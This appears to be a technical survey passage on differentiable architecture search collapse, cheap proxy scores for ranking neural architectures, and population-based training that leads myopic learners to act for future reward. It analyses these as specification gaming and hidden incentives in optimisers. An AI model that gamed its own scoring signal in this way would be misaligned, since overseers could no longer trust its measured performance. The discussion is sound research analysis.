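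*Enhancing the Robustness, Efficiency, and Diversity of Differentiable Architecture Search* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2022) tested whether skip connections were responsible by running DARTS five times with them among the candidates and five times without. Test error closely followed the percentage of skip connections in the design when they were included, but when they were excluded it stayed level however long the search lasted and varied less between runs. Li and colleagues put some skip connections back into the final networks by hand, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing them from the search. Chu and colleagues removed them without putting any back and got 96.88% accuracy over seven seeds, barely above the 96.76% of ordinary DARTS. Removing skip connections from the candidates stops the drift, but a good network still needs some of them.

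### Rival explanations

Chu and colleagues attribute the collapse to unfair competition between operations. A skip connection beside a convolution forms a residual block, which makes very deep networks trainable, so the skip connection's weight rises quickly. The softmax then forces the other operations' weights down. The cut keeps the skip connection and discards the convolution that made it useful. If this is right, removing either the skip connection's advantage or the softmax should prevent the collapse. Replacing the softmax with independent weights raised accuracy to about 97.4%. Adding random noise to the skip connections' weights, which weakens their advantage, raised it to 97.12%.

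Chu, Wang and colleagues (2020) argue in *DARTS-* that the skip connection's weight reflects two roles, helping the supernet train and serving as a candidate for the final design. In a residual network, each layer multiplies the gradient on its way back by roughly $\beta + f'$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the skip connection and $f'$ comes from the layer's convolutions. If $\beta$ is small, the gradient can fade before it reaches the early layers. When the researchers made $\beta$ trainable in a standard 50-layer network, it approached 1 within about 40 epochs, whether it started at 0, 0.5 or 1.

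They then gave every edge a second skip connection that was not a candidate:

$$\bar o(x) = \beta x + \sum_o p_o\, o(x)$$

The extra skip connection's weight, $\beta$, falls steadily from 1 to 0 during the search. This connection helps training, so the candidate skip connection's weight no longer has to serve that purpose. On one of Zela and colleagues' search spaces, the average error fell from 4.58% to 2.65%. Starting $\beta$ at only 0.1 still reduced it to 3.11%.

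**Sharp minima.** Zela and colleagues suggest that the search settles where the validation loss curves sharply as $\alpha$ changes. The cut moves $\alpha$ to a nearby point, where the loss can be much higher if the curvature is high. They measured curvature by the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives with respect to $\alpha$. Across 24 designs from one search space, this eigenvalue had a correlation of 0.867 with the test error after retraining. Accuracy never dropped much at the cut when curvature was low.

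The *DARTS-* experiments are evidence against using this eigenvalue as a warning sign. It grew in most of those searches too, yet the networks were good. In one comparison, ordinary DARTS and the modified version had similar eigenvalues of 0.52 and 0.42, but their networks reached 94.84% and 97.58% accuracy. When Chu and colleagues moved $\alpha$ further in random directions, accuracy fell more gently in the modified version, so flatness may still matter even if curvature at a single point measures it badly. The argument also has a gap, because the final network is retrained from scratch and its loss just after the cut need not determine its final accuracy.

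Liang and colleagues report that the supernet reached 99% accuracy on its training half but only 88% on the validation half of CIFAR-10, and 60% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They argue that the later cells overfit, which makes skip connections attractive because they deliver features straight from the early cells. When they let cells differ by depth, the first ones were mostly convolutions and the last ones mostly skip connections. DARTS makes all cells of a kind share one design, so the later cells' preference for skip connections would spread to the rest.

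*Stabilizing DARTS with Amended Gradient Estimation on Architectural Parameters* (2019) instead attributes the collapse to the approximation used to compute the gradient for $\alpha$. The search became more stable with a more accurate estimate. If so, the collapse is partly a failure of search, as in the case where truncated gradients moved Adam's learning rate in the wrong direction.

*Rethinking Architecture Selection in Differentiable NAS* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) questions the assumption that the operation with the largest mixing weight is the best one to keep. Its test was to reduce an edge to each operation in turn and train the rest of the supernet until it recovered. In a search space with only skip connections and one type of convolution, the skip connection had the larger weight on 12 of 14 edges, but the supernet did better with the convolution on half of the edges.

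Their theory explains why the weights mislead. Suppose every edge in a cell is trying to estimate the same ideal features. A skip connection supplies the estimate so far, and a convolution supplies a new one. Let $V_{\text{skip}}$ and $V_{\text{conv}}$ be the variances of their errors. If the errors are uncorrelated, the mixture with the least error has

$$p_{\text{skip}} = \frac{V_{\text{conv}}}{V_{\text{conv}} + V_{\text{skip}}}$$

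If the convolution's error variance is three times the skip connection's, the skip connection gets 75% of the weight. The skip connection tends to be more accurate because its input is already a blend of earlier operations, and it improves as the supernet improves. Its larger weight does not mean that the network could do without the convolution.

Some evidence supports the idea of a shared target. Swapping two edges in every cell of a trained supernet lowered its accuracy from 88.4% to 81.1%, while swapping layers in VGG, an older network without skip connections, lowered accuracy from 92.7% to 9.8%.

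The stronger evidence comes from changing only how operations are selected from a trained supernet. Wang and colleagues removed one operation at a time and kept the one whose removal hurt accuracy most. They briefly retrained the supernet after deciding each edge. On the standard CIFAR-10 search, the average error fell from 3.00% to 2.61%. Brief retraining with the old selection rule gave 2.85%, so most of the gain came from the new rule.

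This account also applies to a case that the theories about skip connections do not directly address. Zela and colleagues built a space whose only options were a convolution and random noise. DARTS picked noise for five of the eight operations in a cell, and the error was 7.20%. Wang and colleagues' rule picked the convolution on edges where noise had the larger weight, and the error fell to 2.64%. Wang and colleagues then kept all the mixing weights equal throughout the search, so that $\alpha$ was not optimized at all, and results on these spaces were about as good. Their explanation seems the best supported of the five, though it doesn't rule out the others. *DARTS-* still selects operations by weight and gets good networks, so the weights can be informative once the skip connection no longer has two roles.

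### Whether the search gamed its score

With learned optimizers, one could distinguish gaming from breakdown by asking whether the harmful behaviour raised the score. In differentiable architecture search, the drift to skip connections accompanied a better score. Wang and colleagues found that skip connections' lead over convolutions kept growing as the supernet's validation accuracy rose, as their formula predicts.

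Zela and colleagues saw the same conflict in a different task, estimating depth from pairs of images. The supernet with the lowest validation error, 3.28, produced a network with a test error of 3.37. With much heavier augmentation during the search, the supernet's validation error rose to 7.45, but the final network's test error fell to 2.33. Heavier augmentation also makes the supernet harder to train, which may explain some of the rise. Even so, choosing between these searches by the supernet's error would have led to the worse network.

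The drift to skip connections therefore fits Krakovna and colleagues' definition of specification gaming. DARTS lowered the mixture's loss, which was what it was scored on, but did not produce the network the designers wanted. Zela and colleagues call this overfitting to the validation data, but more images of the same kind would not remove the difference between a mixture and a single operation. The noise case fits less well, because nobody has shown that noise helped the supernet. In that search space the removal test favoured the convolution, so the fault may lie entirely in how the designers read the weights.

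In the standard search, gradient descent adjusts 224 numbers that set the mixing weights, 112 for each of two kinds of cell. A rule chosen by the designers then turns these numbers into a network. The search does not involve a learner that pursues a goal of its own.

### Repairs

Early stopping keeps the search objective unchanged but ends the search before the architecture degrades. The usual rule of stopping when validation loss no longer improves doesn't help, because the search keeps lowering that loss. Liang and colleagues instead stop when a cell contains two skip connections, or when the ranking of the trainable operations has not changed for about ten epochs. Their search ends at around epoch 35 on CIFAR-10 and epoch 18 on CIFAR-100. Under the same training conditions, their method averaged 2.50% error on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.72% for DARTS.

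The two-skip rule fixes part of the design before the search begins. Chu and colleagues trained seven random networks with exactly two skip connections per cell, without any search. These networks averaged 97.01% accuracy, higher than DARTS. Zela and colleagues' rule makes no assumption about the number of skip connections. It stops the search when the curvature rises sharply and returns the design from five epochs earlier. This improved the average result in all 12 combinations of search space and dataset they tested. Given the *DARTS-* results, however, it could also reject good designs.

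Other repairs change what the search optimizes. *Fair DARTS* gives each operation an independent weight $\sigma(\alpha_i)$ between 0 and 1 and adds a term to the score that pushes these weights towards the two ends:

$$L_{\text{val}} - \frac{c}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\sigma(\alpha_i) - 0.5\right)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights and $c$ sets the strength of the term. The term narrows the gap between the mixture and the final design, but it added only about a tenth of a percentage point to accuracy. Adding it to ordinary DARTS, which keeps the softmax, led to even more skip connections. *DARTS-* keeps the validation loss but changes the network it is measured on by adding an extra connection. This connection fades out by the end of the search, so the final supernet is an ordinary one.

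A third group keeps the scoring formula but changes how the operations compete or how the supernet is trained. *Operation-level Progressive Differentiable Architecture Search* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2023) adds candidates one at a time, ending with the skip connection, and reached a CIFAR-10 error of 2.63%. Li and colleagues leave the skip connection out of the search and later use it to fill some of the channels of weaker operations. Their error was 2.75% after 50 epochs of search and 2.85% after 1,000. When they also left skip connections out of the final network, it was 3.38%. Zela and colleagues strengthen the regularization of the supernet's ordinary weights. This made no difference on the original CIFAR-10 search, but it lowered the error on CIFAR-100 from 20.58% to 18.01%. The default of 50 epochs may already act as early stopping on CIFAR-10, where Liu and colleagues developed the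 original method.

The table gives CIFAR-10 test errors on the four spaces where Zela and colleagues first showed DARTS failing.

| Candidates on each edge | DARTS | Curvature stopping | Stronger weight penalty | *DARTS-* | Removal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two preselected operations | 3.84% | 3.01% | 2.78% | 2.68% | 3.50% |
| Skip, convolution | 4.85% | 3.26% | 3.31% | 2.63% | 2.79% |
| Skip, convolution, zero | 3.34% | 2.74% | 2.51% | 2.42% | 2.49% |
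| Noise, convolution | 7.20% | 3.71% | 3.56% | 2.86% | 2.64% |

Most of these figures come from the best of three or four searches, so small differences mean little. Stopping the search early recovers much of the lost performance, but in every row at least one method that changes the supernet, or how the final architecture is cut from it, does better.

The supernet's validation curve doesn't reveal the collapse. The reliable check is to extract an architecture from the supernet at several points in the search and retrain each one, as Zela and colleagues did every five epochs. In the original DARTS paper, Liu and colleagues used a version that takes less compute. They ran four searches, retrained the resulting architectures for 100 epochs instead of 600, and chose the best.

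## Cheap scores that stand in for trained accuracy in architecture search

Fully training every candidate takes too much compute for most architecture searches. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) puts one full CIFAR-10 training run at 4 GPU-hours. At that rate, training even the 15,625 designs in NAS-Bench-201, a small search space that researchers use for testing, would take about seven GPU-years. The DARTS search space has about $10^{18}$ designs.

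Architecture searches rank candidates by a proxy score, a faster measurement that stands in for trained accuracy. In Li and Talwalkar's experiments, stopping training early cut the average evaluation time to 19 minutes per candidate, and sharing weights cut it to about 0.8 minutes. Scores that need no training usually take seconds. With any of these shortcuts, a search can raise the proxy score without raising final accuracy. A search can also pick a mediocre design because its score is noisy, which is not specification gaming.

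### Selecting by an imperfect score

Suppose a search scores 1,000 candidates with a proxy that has a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, and both are normally distributed. Let $z$ be a candidate's proxy score and $q$ its quality, each in standard deviations from the mean. Then

$$q = 0.5\,z + \sqrt{0.75}\;e$$

where $e$ is independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of 1,000 normal draws averages 3.24, so the truly best candidate is about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. The candidate with the highest proxy score also has a $z$ of 3.24 on average, but its noise averages zero, so its quality averages only 1.62. That would rank about 53rd out of 1,000.

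The search loses half of the possible gain even without gaming. On average, its pick is still as good as the best candidate found by fully training 12 random ones. Fully training the ten highest scorers and keeping the best raises the average to about 2.7, and using the top 100 instead raises it to about 3.1.

Searching more candidates also keeps helping in this model. With a million candidates, the one with the highest proxy score averages 2.43. If the search were gaming the score, quality would level off or fall as the winning score rose, because the highest scores would come from some feature that does not improve accuracy.

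A correlation near or below zero among the top scorers would be evidence of gaming. Some weakening there is normal, because noise matters more when the scores are close together. In the model above, the correlation falls from 0.5 overall to about 0.23 within the top tenth.

The overall correlation cannot rule this out. Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, proves that a correlation $r$ over $K$ candidates puts no limit on the worst possible loss from choosing the top scorer unless

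$$1 - r^2 < \frac{2.92}{K}$$

With 1,000 candidates, $r$ would have to exceed 0.998. This is a worst-case result, so a much weaker correlation can still be useful in practice.

### Short training

A search that trains each candidate briefly can favour fast early learning over final accuracy, much as a 100-step score favours small learning rates. Shu, Wang and Cai (2019), in *Understanding Architectures Learnt by Cell-based Neural Architecture Search*, examined cells from five well-known searches, including DARTS. A cell is wide if most of its nodes take their input directly from earlier cells, and shallow if the longest path through it has few connections. The cells tended to be among the widest and shallowest that their search spaces allowed. The AmoebaNet cell, found by an evolutionary search, was deeper than necessary. Its longest path had four connections, although two were possible.

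To test whether this shape speeds up training, Shu and colleagues randomly rewired the connections in each cell while keeping its operations. The DARTS cell trained faster and more steadily than its narrower, deeper variants, one of which failed to train at a high learning rate. Changing the operations while keeping the wiring made almost no difference.

A simplified cell with only linear operations helps explain the effect. In the widest version, node $i$ computes $W_i x$ from the input $x$. In the narrowest, it computes $W_i W_{i-1} \cdots W_1 x$, so a small change to one matrix can be magnified by the others. This makes the narrowest cell's loss surface rougher and its gradients noisier.

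Shu and colleagues then rewired the five cells to be as wide and shallow as possible and trained the networks fully. Error rose for four of the five cells on CIFAR-10 and all five on Tiny-ImageNet, but fell for all five on CIFAR-100. The DARTS cell's error went from 2.67% to 2.73% on CIFAR-10, from 30.58% to 31.33% on Tiny-ImageNet and from 16.41% to 16.15% on CIFAR-100. The differences are small, so width does little harm, but fast early training is not a reliable sign of a better network. Repeating a search with longer training would test the cause directly, by showing whether the preference for wide cells weakens.

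Rankings can also change late in training. Li and Talwalkar retrained four DARTS designs and compared them after 100 epochs, when the original DARTS procedure selects one. The design with the lowest error at that point (7.51%) had the highest error of the four after 600 epochs (3.05%). The best design after 600 epochs (2.77%) had ranked third at 100. Chance may explain part of the change, since there were only four designs and each was run once.

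Short training ranks networks well on some problems. *Template-Based Automatic Search of Compact Semantic Segmentation Architectures* (2019) compared short and longer training for 40 networks that label every pixel of an image. The rank correlation, which measures how well two orderings agree, was 0.904 for 20 random designs and 0.734 for 20 designs from the trained search. The normal model would predict a weaker correlation among the selected designs, and these designs beat the random ones under both training lengths.

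Searches often use a smaller network as well as shorter training. *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard* (Yang, 2020) found that designs rank differently in 8-cell networks than in 20-cell networks, the two depths DARTS uses. A search on the smaller network can therefore favour cells that suit a shallow network.

### Shared weights and random choice

A search that uses shared weights can raise a design's accuracy with weights that other designs helped to train. One result is that DARTS drifts towards skip connections. Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, measured how closely the shared-weight ranking of designs matches the true one. They used NAS-Bench-101, which lists 423,624 image classifiers and the accuracy of each after separate training. They trained the shared weights by training a randomly chosen design on each batch of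 data, then ranked up to 200 designs.

They used Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Tau averaged 0.195, so the shared weights ordered about 60% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. In the smallest version of the space, tau was 0.441. For a set of 32 small recurrent language models, it averaged −0.004 and ranged from −0.116 to 0.282 depending on the random seed.

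Yu and colleagues then ran two search methods, ENAS and NAO, on NAS-Bench-101, once with shared weights and once with the benchmark's true accuracies. ENAS uses reinforcement learning to train a controller that proposes designs, and NAO uses a learned predictor of accuracy. The table gives the best accuracy from ten runs and the chance that it beats the best of ten random designs.

| Search | Shared weights | Chance of beating random | True accuracies | Chance of beating random |
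|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAO | 93.33% | 62% | 94.11% | 92% |
| ENAS | 92.54% | 7% | 94.04% | 90% |

Only the source of the scores changed, so the shared weights caused most of the loss. If the score were pure noise, ENAS would have a 50% chance of beating random choice. It did much worse, possibly because the shared weights led it to poor designs, but ten random designs would do equally badly about 7% of the time. The evidence is stronger for a noisy score than for a gamed one.

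In the full DARTS space, random choice was hard to beat even after final training. Three searches averaged between 96.62% and 96.86% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while random designs averaged 96.48%. On a language task, two of the three searches did worse than random choice. Researchers had designed these spaces so carefully that almost any design in them performs well, so a search can add little.

Li and Talwalkar gave random search about the same budget as DARTS. One version sampled over 700 designs, trained each for one epoch, and repeatedly gave the best quarter four times as much training. Another version trained shared weights on random designs and used them to choose among 5,000 more.

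| Method | Average CIFAR-10 error |
|---|---|
| Best of 24 random designs, from the DARTS paper | 3.29% |
| Random search with early stopping | 3.03% |
| Random search with shared weights | 2.85% |
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 2.78% |

A larger random search removed about half of DARTS's apparent advantage, and shared weights removed most of the rest. Over six runs, the shared-weight version averaged 2.92%. Shared weights can therefore be useful even though they rank designs poorly. In the normal model, a tau of 0.195 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3, and the top scorer among 5,000 designs would still average 1.1 standard deviations above the mean. The survey *Weight-Sharing Neural Architecture Search* (2020) describes random search as less efficient than weight-sharing methods. These results are consistent with that, since the best random search here also used shared weights.

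### Scores computed without training

Training-free scores usually come from passing one batch of data through a network with random starting weights. NASWOT, for example, measures how differently the network's units respond to different images. Synflow adds up a contribution from every weight, so it tends to grow with the number of weights. A search can often raise such scores by making the network larger.

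In *NAS-Bench-Suite-Zero*, Krishnakumar, White and colleagues (2022) computed 13 scores on 28 tasks. Four were simple baselines, including the number of parameters and arithmetic operations. For two search spaces, the table shows how strongly some of the other scores correlate with the number of parameters. NAS-Bench-301 covers the DARTS space.

| Score | NAS-Bench-101 | NAS-Bench-301 |
|---|---|---|
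| Zen-score | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| NASWOT | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| Synflow | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| SNIP | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Fisher | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Jacov | −0.18 | −0.10 |
| Validation accuracy | 0.09 | 0.47 |

In the DARTS space, choosing a network by Zen-score or NASWOT comes close to choosing the largest one, though accuracy depends on size much less than these scores do. Fisher and Jacov hardly depend on size, but they don't predict accuracy any better. Across all the benchmarks, NASWOT and the operation count agreed best with accuracy. SNIP did well on NAS-Bench-201 but on average did worse than both size baselines elsewhere.

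Krishnakumar and colleagues tried to remove such biases by dividing each score by the unwanted quantity plus a constant. On one dataset, Synflow had a correlation of 0.57 with cell size (the number of active operations). Reducing this to 0.35, which was accuracy's own correlation with cell size, raised Synflow's correlation with accuracy from 0.68 to 0.71. Removing the bias entirely lowered the correlation with accuracy to 0.64. In the DARTS space, NASWOT strongly favoured convolutions over pooling. Without that preference, its correlation with accuracy fell from 0.49 to 0.03, so most of the original correlation may have come from counting convolutions.

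### Newer scores and the top of the ranking

*ZAPS* (Touayouch, Najem and Benjelloun, 2026) provides unusually clear evidence that a score can track accuracy well overall but fail among the designs it ranks highest. On NAS-Bench-201 with CIFAR-10, NASWOT had the highest overall rank correlation of the 13 scores, 0.775, yet its top 200 designs included none of the 100 most accurate. Random sets of 200 designs included 1.4 of those 100 on average, and under the normal model, the top 200 from a score with NASWOT's correlation would include nearly half of them.

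NASWOT's top 200 also did worse than a random 200 when judged by their best design, which fell 0.91% short of the best accuracy in the space, compared with 0.66% for the random set. A search can evidently keep raising the NASWOT score after accuracy stops improving, which fits gaming, although the loss is less than one percentage point. The experiment does not identify the feature responsible. NASWOT did less badly on CIFAR-100, where it found seven of the top 100 designs. Synflow, whose scores correlate less with accuracy overall, found 22 on CIFAR-10 and 36 on CIFAR-100.

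Averaging the rankings from all 13 scores found none of the top 100 architectures on CIFAR-10. Touayouch and colleagues attribute this to overlap between the scores. For instance, the parameter and operation counts had a correlation of 0.996, so averaging them counts the same errors twice.

*CoRA-NAS* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared more recent scores with the parameter count. The first three columns of the table give rank correlations with accuracy. In the width-only space, designs differ only in the number of channels per layer. The last column gives the CIFAR-100 accuracy of the design each score ranked highest among 3,000 NAS-Bench-201 designs, averaged over five samples.

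| Score | NAS-Bench-201 | NAS-Bench-101 | Width-only | Accuracy of the pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | 0.724 | 0.397 | 0.824 | 70.73% |
| ZiCo | 0.790 | 0.621 | 0.841 | 70.73% |
| SWAP | 0.859 | 0.398 | 0.703 | 70.73% |
| Dextr | 0.874 | 0.649 | −0.786 | 70.48% |
| MeCo | 0.886 | 0.595 | −0.891 | 69.42% |
| AZ-NAS | 0.897 | 0.676 | 0.756 | 69.99% |

By Yang and colleagues' figures, ZiCo beats the parameter count in every space they tested, though by only 0.017 in the width-only one. Their conclusion that no single score robustly beats the size baselines across spaces is therefore slightly too strong. Dextr and MeCo have negative correlations in the width-only space, so a search that maximized either score there would tend to choose poor networks.

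The last column is stronger evidence against these scores. Choosing networks by ZiCo or SWAP gave the same average accuracy and spread as choosing by parameter count on all three datasets, so the chosen networks were probably the same. The version of SWAP in this test includes a term for size. AZ-NAS and MeCo had the highest correlations on NAS-Bench-201, but choosing by them gave worse networks than choosing by parameter count. The best accuracy available was about 73.4%.

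Yang and colleagues also had several methods each choose one cell from the same 100,000 designs in the DARTS space, then trained each chosen cell with five seeds. The AZ-NAS cell had an error of 3.11%, and a randomly chosen cell had an error of 3.09%. AZ-NAS showed no advantage over random choice, although one cell per method is a small sample.

Newer scores transfer somewhat better between search spaces. *Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search with Weighted Response Correlation* (2025) reports that its score weakens less than most between NAS-Bench-201 and NAS-Bench-101. But overall correlation is still a common measure. *Bi-EZP* (2026), which evolves new scores with a language model, uses Kendall's tau as its primary measure, and a high tau over a whole space can hide a failure like NASWOT's.

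### Learned accuracy predictors

A predictor learns from a few trained designs to estimate the accuracy of the rest. A search can raise predicted accuracy by finding designs whose accuracy the predictor overestimates, which are most likely to be unlike the predictor's training examples.

Krishnakumar and colleagues trained a predictor on 100 designs and tested it on 1,000 others. Its predictions had a rank correlation with accuracy of 0.640 when it used only the structure of each design and 0.908 when it also used the 13 training-free scores. But the test designs were a random sample, whereas a search looks for the designs with the highest predictions, which are more likely to be overestimates.

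*CoRA-NAS* adjusts a training-free ranking by training a small share of the designs for a few epochs, which takes about 1% of the compute needed to train them all. In the width-only space, this raised the overall correlation from 0.747 to 0.894. Yet on CIFAR-100 its top pick had an accuracy of only 67.60%, because the method relied too heavily on one misleading early training curve. Briefly training a shortlist from the original ranking and choosing from that gave 70.24%, close to the shortlist's best of 70.74%. The correction worked well in the DARTS space, where the cell it chose had an error of 2.81%.

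A predictor can also learn the errors in its training data. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, when NAO was trained on shared-weight scores, its final design was always one of the random designs it had started with, so the search added nothing. NAO did better when trained on true accuracies, which suggests that the problem lay more in the data than in the predictor.

Touayouch and colleagues reduce this risk by fully evaluating the designs that the predictor ranks highly and then refitting it. With 200 evaluations on NAS-Bench-201, their method found 52% of the true top 100 on CIFAR-10, compared with 35% for the best established search method. Without the training-free scores as inputs, it found 31%. Scores that mislead a search when used alone can therefore still be useful as inputs to a predictor that is repeatedly refitted to real accuracies.

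### Operation counts in place of measured speed

Designers who want a fast network often have the search limit the number of arithmetic operations. The search can lower this count without making the network much faster, because a chip also spends time moving data.

A standard 3 × 3 convolution that turns 64 channels of 56 × 56 features into another 64 needs about 116 million multiplications. A depthwise convolution, which filters each channel separately, needs 1.8 million, or 64 times fewer. But both layers read about 200,000 feature values and write about 200,000 more. Including weights, the depthwise layer moves about 402,000 values and the standard one about 438,000, a difference of only 8%. On a chip that spends most of its time moving data, the depthwise layer would be almost as slow as the standard one. Similarly, a skip connection that adds two sets of features needs no multiplications,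 but it still has to read both sets and write the result.

This proxy is easier to replace than the others. Training hardly changes a network's speed, so a builder can time an untrained candidate on the device that will run it.

### Checks before trusting a score

A random-search baseline needs the same search space and final training as the method it is compared with, and a comparable budget. Some early comparisons fell far short of this. According to Li and Talwalkar, the original ENAS paper tested a single random design. The comparison also needs several seeds, because Li and Talwalkar's own shared-weight search gave average errors between 2.85% and 3.00% over six runs.

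To compare a score with a size-only baseline, the builder also ranks the same candidates by parameter count and fully trains the top networks from each ranking. If the same networks come out on top in both, as seems to have happened with ZiCo and parameter count, the score doesn't improve the selection. Comparing candidates of equal size shows whether the score measures anything besides size.

Checking the top of the ranking takes more computation. In the worked example, a sound proxy has a correlation of about 0.23 with quality among the top tenth of candidates. A builder would need to train about 100 of them fully to distinguish that correlation from zero. At 4 GPU-hours each, this takes about 17 GPU-days, several times as much computation as a DARTS search. This is one reason to test new scores on benchmarks that already include trained accuracies. A precaution that takes less computation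 is to rescore a shortlist by a separate method before the final choice, as *Low-Rank Weight Sharing for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) does. This guards against errors specific to the first score, but not errors that both methods share.

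## Population-based training that makes short-sighted learners act for the future

Unlike most architecture searches, population-based training keeps the weights of its best learners, and so keeps their behaviour. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike used gradient updates to train learners only on their immediate reward, and added population-based training as an outer loop. The reward stayed the same, but many learners began to give up some immediate reward for a larger one a step later.

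*Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method to tune settings such as the learning rate during a single training run. Several learners train in parallel, each with its own weights and settings, and each periodically compares its score with the others'. A learner that is doing badly copies the weights and settings of a better one (the "exploit" step), then randomly changes the copied settings (the "explore" step).

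In Krueger and colleagues' version, the outer loop replaces the worst fifth of the learners every $T$ inner steps, then randomly changes every learner's settings but not its weights. The number $T$ is called the interval.

### Incentives that a learner does or does not follow

A learner's outputs can change the data it receives later, which Krueger and colleagues call auto-induced distributional shift. Suppose a news site scores its recommender on how well it predicts clicks. The recommender can raise its score by learning to predict readers better, or by changing readers so that they are easier to predict. Such shifts can be desirable, as when a collision alarm predicts a crash and the driver brakes and avoids it.

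Krueger and colleagues use four terms for how a learner relates to an incentive:

- An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve the score.
- It is *revealed* if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would learn the behaviour more often than chance.
- It is *hidden* if the learner would not.
- The learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

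A learner may fail to pursue a revealed incentive because the task is too hard or the training is too short. Krueger and colleagues therefore made their tests simple enough that a revealed incentive should show up in the learner's behaviour. These terms can apply to a learner that doesn't represent a goal.

### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

In the reinforcement-learning test, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward also depends on its own previous choice.

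| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting raises the agent's current reward by 1/2 and lowers its next reward by 1, whatever it did at the previous step. An agent that always defects averages −1/2 per step, while one that always cooperates averages 0.

The agent has no inputs, so it cannot observe its last choice. Its whole policy is one number, which a logistic function turns into a probability of defecting. The inner loop adjusts that number with REINFORCE, a standard method that makes actions more likely when they lead to higher reward. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, which gives future rewards no weight. An agent trained this way should learn to defect, and it fails the test if it cooperates more than it defects.

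Agents trained without an outer loop almost never failed. Krueger and colleagues then used population-based training to tune the learning rate, scoring each agent by its reward on the last step of each interval. They tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. Agents in large populations with short intervals often failed. A large population is more likely to contain an agent that cooperates unusually often, and short intervals give the outer loop more chances to copy it. Short intervals also leave the inner loop less time to push the copies back towards defection.

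The supervised test has the same structure. The learner predicts two random targets, both with mean zero, and its loss is the squared error. The second target always has a variance of 1. The first has a variance of $\sigma^2$, but is exactly zero if the learner's last prediction for the second target was above 0.5. Predicting zero for both targets minimizes the expected loss on the current step. Predicting just over 0.5 for the second target adds about 0.25 to that loss and removes $\sigma^2$ from the next step's expected loss, so it lowers the total loss over time if $\sigma^2$ is more than 0.25. Plain gradient descent passed this test too, while population-based training with many learners often failed it.

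### Why the outer loop favours cooperation

The payoff table can be written as a formula. Let $s$ be 1 if the agent cooperated last time and 0 if it defected, and let $p$ be its probability of cooperating now. Its expected reward is

$$r = s - \tfrac12 p - \tfrac12$$

The inner loop treats $s$ as fixed, so raising $p$ lowers the reward and the update pushes towards defection. But an agent that keeps the same policy for a while also determines $s$, which averages $p$. Its average reward is then $\tfrac12 p - \tfrac12$, which rises with $p$. An agent that cooperates 90% of the time averages −0.05, while one that cooperates 10% of the time averages −0.45.

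The truncated gradients that moved Adam's learning rate the wrong way also left out delayed effects. The omission was a fault in that case, but here the designers rely on it to keep the agent short-sighted, and the outer loop makes the agent act for the future anyway.

Krueger and colleagues suggest two ways this could happen. The outer loop may optimize over a longer time than the inner loop, or it may use the correlation between an agent's present policy and its previous action. Only the second can explain why population-based training produced cooperation even with an interval of one step.

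They illustrate the one-step case with five agents that always cooperate and do no inner learning. One agent switches to defecting and earns 1/2 while the others earn 0, so the outer loop copies it over a second agent. On the next step the copy earns 1/2, because the agent it replaced had cooperated, but the original defector earns −1/2. Krueger and colleagues say this cycle repeats, but under their rules the defectors die out within a few more steps. Both earn −1/2 on the third step, and a cooperator replaces one of them. A cooperator replaces the other after the fifth step.

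The example explains how cooperation can last but not how it could spread from nothing. A lone cooperator among defectors earns −1 on its first step, and with an interval of one the outer loop overwrites it immediately. This mattered less in the experiments because the agents started with random policies and many already cooperated often. Selection is also noisier than the averages imply, because the highest reward, 1/2, goes to an agent that has just switched from cooperating to defecting.

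Krueger and colleagues tested each explanation with an algorithm that had only one of the two properties. To test the longer time span, they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to maximize the total reward over the last $T$ steps. Agents acted for the future only when $T$ was more than 1. This is unsurprising, because constant cooperation earns $T/2 - 1$ more than constant defection over $T$ steps. It earns 1/2 less when $T$ is 1, the same when $T$ is 2, and more when $T$ is greater than 2.

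### Q-learning without an outer loop

For the correlation, they used Q-learning with a discount factor of zero and no outer loop. This agent keeps a running average of the reward that followed each action. It usually takes the action with the higher average and acts at random on a tenth of the steps. If its last action were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, so the agent would defect. But if the agent has a habit, its present action tends to match its last one, so the averages give more weight to the matching outcomes, which are −1/2 for defection and 0 for cooperation.

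The agent kept cooperating about 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs, and in 10 of the full set of 30. The cooperation persisted in runs of 50,000 steps, compared with 3,000 originally, though Krueger and colleagues have no proof that it lasts forever.

These failures occurred only when the agent had an artificial start. Krueger and colleagues gave it one made-up experience of defecting twice in a row, which set its estimate for defection to −1/2, and set the starting state as if it had just cooperated. Otherwise, it always learned to defect. The experiment shows that correlation alone can sustain cooperation, but it is poor evidence that ordinary Q-learning often behaves this way.

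The cooperating agents' estimates for cooperating and defecting both hovered around −0.07, so these agents did not settle on a belief that cooperation was better. While such an agent cooperates, its occasional random defections earn 1/2 and raise its average for defection until it switches. It then defects for a short spell, repeatedly earning −1/2, which lowers the average again. If one ignores the brief transitions between spells, the two estimates balance when the agent cooperates about 89% of the time, at a value of about −0.05, close to what the experiment found. Agents that settled on defection stayed there because their rare attempts to cooperate usually earned −1.

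### What changed in the learner

In the reinforcement-learning test, population-based training could change each agent's learning rate and the parameter that sets its probability of defecting. The reward, discount factor and update rule stayed the same. A lower learning rate may have helped cooperation survive, because it slows the inner loop's push towards defection.

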